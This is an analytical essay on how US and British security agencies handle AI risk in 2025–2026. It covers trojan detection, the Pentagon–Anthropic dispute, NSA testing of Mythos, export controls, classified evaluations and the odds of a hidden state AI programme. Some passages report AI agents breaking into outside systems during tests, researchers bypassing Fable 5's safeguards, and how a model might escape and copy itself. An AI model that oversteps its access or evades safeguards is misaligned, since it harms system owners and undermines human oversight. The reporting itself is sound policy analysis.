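Security agencies also pay for research that could make AI safer. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme. Its aim was to detect "Trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model during training. In IARPA's example, somebody adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The model still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests, but a car that relies on it could drive past a stop sign with a yellow square.

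TrojAI began with the threat of a human attacker, but its central problem also applies to loss of control, because a model that had developed unwanted aims might behave well under test and differently later. Methods for finding planted behaviour might also help find unwanted aims, although a planted trigger is simpler and researchers know it exists. The programme is good evidence that the intelligence community understood years ago that testing can miss what a model will do, but only slight evidence that anyone there was worried about AI acting on its own.

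Biden broadened the work in NSM-25, which told the Pentagon, ODNI, the NSA and other bodies to prioritise research on AI safety, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Trump repealed that instruction, but NSPM-11 has a shorter one, which tells agencies to prioritise research on reliable, steerable and controllable AI. His AI Action Plan also recommends a programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

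Two administrations that agreed on little else both asked for research into controlling AI, which counts against the idea that security officials see the danger and do nothing. But presidential directives don't provide money, and the research instruction in NSPM-11 applies only if Congress has appropriated funds. The research may also speed up the technology, because a general who doesn't trust a model to control a drone might change his mind once researchers have made it more reliable. The Action Plan openly presents better control as a way to use AI more widely in defence.

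### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain had declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens and help the economy grow.

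The institute still works on preventing accidents, although its new name could suggest that Britain had decided to concentrate on enemies. It has teams working on human control and alignment, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that started with £15 million. Some critics still had reason to object, because the institute did stop focusing on bias and discrimination.

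Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised zones where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to power, and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI by 2030. These policies are much the same as those of the United States, but ministers justified them mainly by economic growth rather than a military race.

In June 2025, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also dropping the word "safety". CAISI still tests frontier models for national security risks. Both governments found "safety" an awkward word for a policy of growth and competition, but both kept paying people to look for dangerous behaviour in the models.

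## How agencies acted when safety limits got in their way

A government can fund safety research and still drop a precaution that gets in its way. In 2026, American officials several times had to choose between a powerful tool and a limit on its use. Such choices are usually better evidence of what officials value than speeches in favour of both, because officials have to give something up either way.

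Outsiders can learn from an agency's choice only if they know what its officials believed and what else they could have done. Suppose an agency values a new model at 10 and counts an accident with it as a loss of 500 (both figures are invented). Using the model makes sense if the agency puts the chance of an accident below 2 percent. An agency that estimated the chance at 1 percent would use the model and knowingly accept the risk. An agency that had never thought about accidents would use it too, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart without a record of what their staff believed. What officials say may not reveal their beliefs either, because they bluff in negotiations and, in court, give the reasons their lawyers expect to win with.

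### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks and awarded it one of its AI contracts in summer 2025.

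That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that existing law wasn't written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

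Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal.

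Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons for the label, as an appeals court later described them. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter the model. He also doubted that the company would keep its software working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this episode to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

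The Pentagon's complaint has a reasonable argument behind it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who relies on Claude to plan a raid can't stop halfway to ask whether the plan breaches a contract. This would justify choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it is a weaker justification for forbidding contractors to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

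### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic under the other law on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand.

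| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, because it shapes what Claude will do, whatever its motive |
| Did the Pentagon punish it for its opinions? | Yes, unlawfully | No, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

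The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

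### What the Pentagon was defending

Lin compared the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage with its behaviour. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after it, his department kept negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The first of these facts is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. A country can distrust a neighbour while relying on its gas for heating, and that reliance makes the distrust more serious. The continued negotiations are harder to reconcile with distrust, because few people would seek a contract with a company they expected to sabotage them.

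Some of the judges in Washington thought the nature of AI might justify the Pentagon's caution. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability had driven the decision, the Pentagon should also have hesitated over Anthropic's competitors, but in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

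In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If he was being candid, the Pentagon gave up a supplier it admired over uses it didn't want, which makes most sense as a dispute about who sets the limits. The dispute could also be read as indifference to risk, since in January Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract, in a memorandum that promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

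Parnell's assurance is limited, because "lawful" covers whatever Congress has not yet prohibited, and the Pentagon can revise its own policy on autonomous weapons. The ruling may discourage other companies from setting limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Michael has since described the refusal more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If they did, the Pentagon had an ordinary practical reason to look elsewhere. But according to the undisputed facts in the California order, Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

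The third possible reading, that defence needs the tools, explains only part of what happened. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, which shows that Claude was useful and that removing it took time. But Hegseth preferred losing Claude to accepting two limits on it, so he can't have considered it indispensable.

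None of this is much evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about loss of control. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude would make mistakes, and to surveillance mostly because of what officials could do with a tool that worked. An official who feared losing control of AI could have taken either side, because he might want developers to keep limits on their models, or he might distrust a private company that can retrain a system the army depends on.

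### The NSA and Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its agencies, the NSA, was trying out Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but kept it from the public because people could misuse its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was using the preview version despite the blacklist. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but later reporting supports it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* cites current and former officials who told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and checking how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian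 networks.

Critics see hypocrisy in this. Axios pointed out that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. Michael answered in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling, because it was particularly good at finding and repairing flaws. The distinction has some merit, since an experiment by NSA specialists is easier to supervise than a chatbot on thousands of military computers, and testing a network involves neither of the two disputed uses. But a supplier that might sabotage its product would be a strange choice for examining military defences, so the NSA's use of Mythos is good evidence that at least some officials didn't believe the sabotage claim.

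It also fits the third reading much better than the Pentagon's treatment of Claude does, because the NSA can use such a model to both defend and attack networks.

TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* repeats Senator Mark Warner's account of a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Rudd reportedly told Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. No government agency has confirmed this. If Warner's account is accurate, an intelligence chief knew about a serious danger before the public did and told at least one legislator. The danger was misuse, since the model was doing what the testers had asked.

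### The export order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* called the measure unprecedented and noted that the administration had recently suggested it wouldn't require licences for models.

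The government has not published the letter, so what is known about its reasons is mostly second-hand. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive contacted officials about it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another, single-source account in which officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised that concern with the company. It called the flaw in the safeguards narrow and said the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* adds that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described.

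By 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had restored access for a list of trusted companies and government agencies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 1 July, 19 days after the order, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the US would lift the remaining restrictions.

The episode counts against the theory that the government encourages AI whatever the danger. Officials interrupted an American company's main new product three days after its release, at a large commercial cost, because they thought criminals or China might use it. But the episode fits the race argument well, because the order restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train stronger ones. The order's effects were also uneven. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after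 US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. If the intelligence community were secretly steering AI policy, it would presumably have protected its own access. The interruption looks more like one department acting without working out how it would affect another, which supports the explanation that officials disagree or fail to coordinate.

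After the government had lifted the restrictions, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a model on government computers, or testing it for security. The NSA had just taken on the job of deciding which new models need the government's scrutiny, and it needs to see them to do that. An agency would want to see every model whether it feared the technology or wanted to exploit it, so the remark doesn't show that the NSA wants AI without limits.

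Kosiba also said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce. He was concerned about whether the agency's use of them complies with surveillance law. Human review is a safeguard against abuse, but it would do little against a model that acted on its own between checks.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

The incidents of that summer were much closer to loss of control. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Neither company had meant its models to reach these systems.

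The White House relied mainly on the companies to fix the problem, through the voluntary accord and its December deadlines. It asked for controls against unexpected access but let the companies design them and choose their auditors. It gave the review of incident reporting to Clayton's task force. Senators have proposed a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

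Clayton has defended relying on existing law, and companies do know their own test environments far better than an outside agency does. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have asked him for a national plan. Under the voluntary approach, though, a company that reports an accident may suffer for it while a competitor that keeps quiet doesn't.

In June, officials sent a binding order within days when they thought foreigners might misuse a model, but the White House only asked for promises after models accessed systems nobody had told them to access. Officials may have considered the agents less dangerous than hackers with Mythos. They may also have had a legal reason, since export law applies to foreign access and doesn't obviously apply to an American company's tests of its own model. But the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could probably disrupt a laboratory's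 research if officials wanted it to.

The White House set deadlines and mentioned unexpected access, so indifference doesn't explain its response well. The response fits better with the Pentagon's position on Claude. Hegseth insisted that no company may limit what the government does with AI, and the White House let companies decide how to control the AI they build. In both cases, officials protected their freedom to use the technology and avoided taking charge of how companies develop it. Officials who believed that defence needs better models soon would adopt the same policy.

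By the autumn, White House officials knew that models could break into systems without being told to, and they had seen one order take two models off the market. They still settled for voluntary promises, which is closer to tolerating a known risk than anything in the dispute over Claude. But the risk they accepted was of more break-ins by AI agents during testing, and they may not have regarded those as early signs of a catastrophe.

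## Classified testing and the question of a hidden programme

Since the summer of 2026, a presidential order has kept part of the US government's AI testing secret, so officials may have results that could help them judge those break-ins better than outsiders can. Test scores are easy to keep secret. It would be very hard to hide an AI programme well ahead of anything companies sell, though some people suspect that a government already has one.

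### What the June order does

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. In the published text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave officials 60 days to set up a process for testing new models. It works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
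2. The NSA's director, after consulting White House and other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

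AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) places the 30 days before a model's public release. The order's wording allows for an earlier period, since a company may share a model with partners for weeks before selling it to everyone. But at meetings in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, sources told Axios. A check at that stage would miss accidents during training or internal use.

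Taking part is voluntary. The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so a company could release a covered model even if the NSA's tests had found serious risks. The government has other powers, though. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models.

The licensing clause looks like a decision to reject a precaution, which would support the claim that the government tolerates the risk. But Trump's order refers only to "new national security considerations", not to a catastrophe, and he may have lacked the legal power to create a licensing system without Congress.

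### What a test of hacking can reveal

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but a public assessment gives some idea of what it might contain. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described two tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

One test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The most capable models achieved the most serious result, being able to run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which an expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. Leading American models reached step 28.5 of the 32-step attack on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17, although it completed the whole attack in one of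 ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack.

Both tests measure what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack. That ability matters for loss of control, because a model would probably need it to break out of a company's computers and copy itself elsewhere. A very low score would therefore be somewhat reassuring, but a high score doesn't indicate whether the model would do this without instructions. To find out, testers would have to give it an ordinary job, leave it an opportunity to exceed its instructions, and watch what it did.

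The NSA could therefore have the world's best cyber benchmark and still know little about loss of control. Its testers might come across the problem by accident, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If something similar happened in a classified test, the public might not hear about it.

### Rules that only the companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The Next Web reports that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework isn't. The White House still kept the framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require publication. The official also said the government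 doesn't have to publish something merely because it is unclassified, according to the Croatian site tportal.

People briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios. To be covered, a model must be closed (users can't download it), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part.

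Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so testing it beforehand is more useful than testing a closed one. Officials may have worried that reviews would put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which Washington can't ask to see in advance.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything blacked out, but the pages showed that two White House technology officials took part in the discussions. The redactions are weak evidence that the government is hiding something alarming, because its lawyers would probably have blacked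 out a dull set of rules just as thoroughly.

### CAISI goes quieter

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. In its reply, the White House praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

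Later reporting supports much of this. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that the centre had stopped making its research public and that in August Congress had begun asking why. AP is an established source for the claim that reports are missing, but its article doesn't show who ordered the halt. The centre had by then changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

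The halt was not complete. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, and NIST, the Commerce Department institute that contains CAISI, also mentioned an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on CAISI's draft guidance. These publications concern testing methods and Chinese models, so they don't contradict the report that officials wanted to keep assessments of American models private.

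According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. This is a more ordinary explanation than a wish to hide alarming results, which is also possible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the export order, but that its results had little influence on the decision. CAISI is also an unlikely place for the government to keep its deepest knowledge of AI, because its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's according to AP.

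### The arguments over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. If developers know the questions, their models can learn the answers, and the score no longer measures ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying governments need tests that models have never seen. His company builds such tests, but the problem is real. A hacking benchmark may also contain unpatched software flaws, and publishing them would help criminals. A published threshold would also let a company train a model to score just below it.

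These are reasons to hide the questions, the scores and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure, such as who reviews a model, how long it takes and whether a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the NSA director has the final say over a threshold that outsiders can't see. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that criteria known only to powerful officials and companies were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

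Other critics worry about competition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a concern that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. Firms outside the meetings may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Secrecy would then leave the government with fewer models to test. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five Democratic senators wrote that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. The senators accepted that part of the government's answer might have to be classified.

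So the government holds, or soon will hold, knowledge about AI that the public lacks. Most of it is probably about hacking, and the developers know much of it too, since the order lets officials share assessments with them. The secrecy is almost no evidence about the results, because officials would have classified the benchmark whether they expected good news or bad.

### Chips and electricity

To build a hidden programme well ahead of publicly known AI, a state would need better methods than the companies have, more computing power, or both.

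Computing power is the easier of these to check. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 of them, which together draw about 22 megawatts. The NSA's data centre in Utah has a reported capacity of 65 megawatts, enough for about 46,000 chips if the agency used the building for nothing else. The NSA could therefore have trained a large model by the standards of 2024 at a site it already owned, without anyone outside noticing.

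Keeping up since then would have been much harder. The planned capacity of the Stargate site at Abilene is about 1.2 gigawatts, or 18 times that of the Utah centre. A secret site that large would need power lines or its own power station, and its cooling equipment would be visible from the air. It would also need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Very few companies can make them, and those companies' investors and customers track where the chips go.

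An agency could rent computing power instead of building its own. The CIA has bought cloud services from Amazon since 2013. An agency could hide a secret training run among a cloud company's other work, but some of the company's engineers would know about it. The company also couldn't rent those chips to other customers during the run.

### Missing researchers and papers

The best-known example of someone detecting a secret programme from a lack of published research comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium atoms can split without an outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to his discovery. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was working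 on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Flerov was right, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than they appear in the story. American physicists began withholding their results in 1940, well before the government had a large bomb project. They did so largely on their own initiative, to keep the results from Germany. Soviet intelligence also didn't need Flerov's inference, because its spies in Britain had already reported on British work towards a bomb.

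His method would raise constant false alarms in AI today, because companies hide their research to protect their profits. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Other companies now publish much less than they used to. If papers on a promising method stopped appearing, an outsider could reasonably suspect a trade secret before a secret government programme.

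If leading AI researchers disappeared from the field, that would be better evidence of a hidden programme than a gap in published papers. Companies compete for these researchers, and when one leaves, former colleagues usually know where they went. If several dozen left the field within a year without joining a company or university, recruiters and reporters would probably notice. A state could recruit unknown graduates instead, but they would have less experience than the staff of the world's best laboratories, which it would be trying to overtake. It could also secretly pay for the work of researchers who stayed in their company jobs, which would be harder to detect.

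### Secret budgets and Sentient

Outsiders have had one good look at America's secret intelligence budget. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of that fiscal year's request, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The request totalled $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA. The documents covered 16 agencies in detail, but the newspaper withheld much of them after consulting officials.

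Other Snowden documents, which the newspaper reported in January 2014, described NSA research on another advanced technology, a quantum computer that could break codes. The work was part of a $79.7 million programme. The documents suggested that the agency, despite its secret funds and strong motive, was no closer to success than civilian laboratories.

That doesn't settle the question for AI, because the budget predates recent large language models and the public saw only part of it. But the totals are now public, and they limit what an agency could spend. The main civilian-led intelligence budget was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and military intelligence received another $29.8 billion. Matching a tenth of the four big technology companies' planned spending would take $72.5 billion a year, nearly all of the first budget, which also pays for satellites, spies and tens of thousands of salaries.

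Sentient, the NRO programme that the forum commenter cited, is an example of what agencies can hide. Sarah Scoles reported in The Verge in 2019 that work on it dated back to at least 2010, when the NRO asked outsiders for papers on the idea. The released records are heavily redacted, but they show that the software helps choose the satellites' targets by looking for patterns in large amounts of data from different sources. Without it, an analyst might have to notice a ship's movement in one image, request another image and wait for the satellite's next pass.

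Sentient may have been more advanced at this job than anything outside government, but the released records don't describe a system that could write software, hold a conversation or do scientific research. Its reputation probably owes more to its name than to those records. The redacted passages could describe something more general, but the redactions themselves aren't evidence of that.

### How long a secret lasts

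David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate how long large conspiracies can stay hidden in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His model assumes that each of N people who know a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose. If N stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

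He estimated p from three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over the FBI's forensic science. He then used the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, which is the most favourable to keeping a secret. It comes from PRISM, which up to 30,000 people might have known about and which lasted about six years before Snowden exposed it.

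The table applies the formula to AI programmes of different sizes. The last column uses a value of p ten times lower, because security agencies vet their staff.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 10 years if p is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 54% | 8% |

A small team could keep its secret for a long time on any of these assumptions. By Grimes's figures, a programme that needed 20,000 builders, engineers and researchers would have a roughly even chance of staying secret for a decade. It could probably stay secret much longer if its staff were unusually discreet.

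The main criticism of the model is that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, so the true value of p may be lower than his most cautious estimate. The model also treats everyone who knows as equally likely to talk, but agencies divide their work so that few people understand the whole. A welder at a secret data centre, for example, might think it stores satellite pictures. The formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 percent, however many people know.

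The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is a useful check on the formula. For a project of that size, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of exposure within three years, yet most Americans learned of the bomb only when President Harry Truman announced it in August 1945. By then Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years. A state may hide a programme from its own citizens more easily than from a rival, so foreign intelligence services would probably learn of a hidden American AI before the public did.

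### Agencies that want what companies have

The best evidence against a hidden American programme is that the agencies seem to want commercial models so badly. The NSA's deputy director asked for access to all of them, and parts of his agency were among the users who lost access to Mythos 5 that June. Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models without delay. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, described AI as essentially the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded.

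Senator Mark Warner's unconfirmed account of how quickly Mythos broke into classified systems also suggests that intelligence agencies have no better model of their own, because an agency that had one would presumably have already found and repaired the flaws Mythos exploited.

None of this is conclusive. An agency with secret AI might still buy commercial models as cover, to test them, or because most of its staff didn't know about the secret one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency with secret AI would pursue commercial models this eagerly 25 percent of the time, and an agency without it 95 percent of the time. An initial 5 percent probability that the hidden programme existed would then fall to about 1.4 percent.

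There is less evidence about China, but the head of the Ministry of State Security has publicly asked for more chips and faster construction of computing networks. He might ask for these even if China had a decisive secret lead, but he would have less need to.

| Possible secret | Traces it would probably leave | Strength of the evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI well ahead of every company's | Huge orders for chips, large power supplies, missing researchers | Strong for the United States, weaker for China |
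| A new method that needs far less computing power | A few researchers who stop publishing | Fairly weak |
| Commercial models adapted with secret data | Contracts that don't describe the uses | Almost none; agencies have the models and the data |
| A specialised system for one task | Small budget items and redacted records | None; Sentient is an example |
| Test results that nobody has published | An order for classified testing | None; the June order provides for them |

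The hardest possibility to assess is that a secret team has found a new method. A few British government cryptographers made an important discovery years before public researchers did. But an AI method is harder to test than a mathematical proof, which can be checked on paper. Methods that work on a small model often fail on a large one, so a secret team would probably need a great deal of computing power to learn whether its idea worked, even if the finished system needed little.

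Secret uses of ordinary models could matter more than a secret model. An agency could connect a commercial model to its hacking tools, give it years of intercepted messages, and let it act with less supervision than a company would allow. The model would be no more capable than the public version, but an error could do much more damage. Outsiders might not be able to see this risk from the maker's published tests or the size of the contract.

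## Past cases of agencies that knew of a danger

Security agencies kept dangerous knowledge and tools secret long before modern AI, and outsiders have since learned a good deal about what agency staff knew. At least one agency understood a serious danger early and carried on, though these older cases don't show what any agency now believes about AI.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

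In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that such a bomb might set the air on fire. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and the heat could make light atoms such as nitrogen fuse, which would release more energy. If the air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation, the reaction would spread around the world.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design work, took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the bomb project. In a later account, retold in Nautilus, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The physicist Hans Bethe and others then examined Teller's figures and concluded that the air would not ignite. The project continued, and its scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

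The best-known calculation is report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote an earlier paper in 1943, so LA-602 may not match exactly what the scientists relied on in 1945. It compares the rate at which reactions between nitrogen nuclei add energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast electrons lose energy as radiation. Most of that radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Dividing the losses by the gains gives a "safety factor", and the reaction dies out if the factor is above 1.

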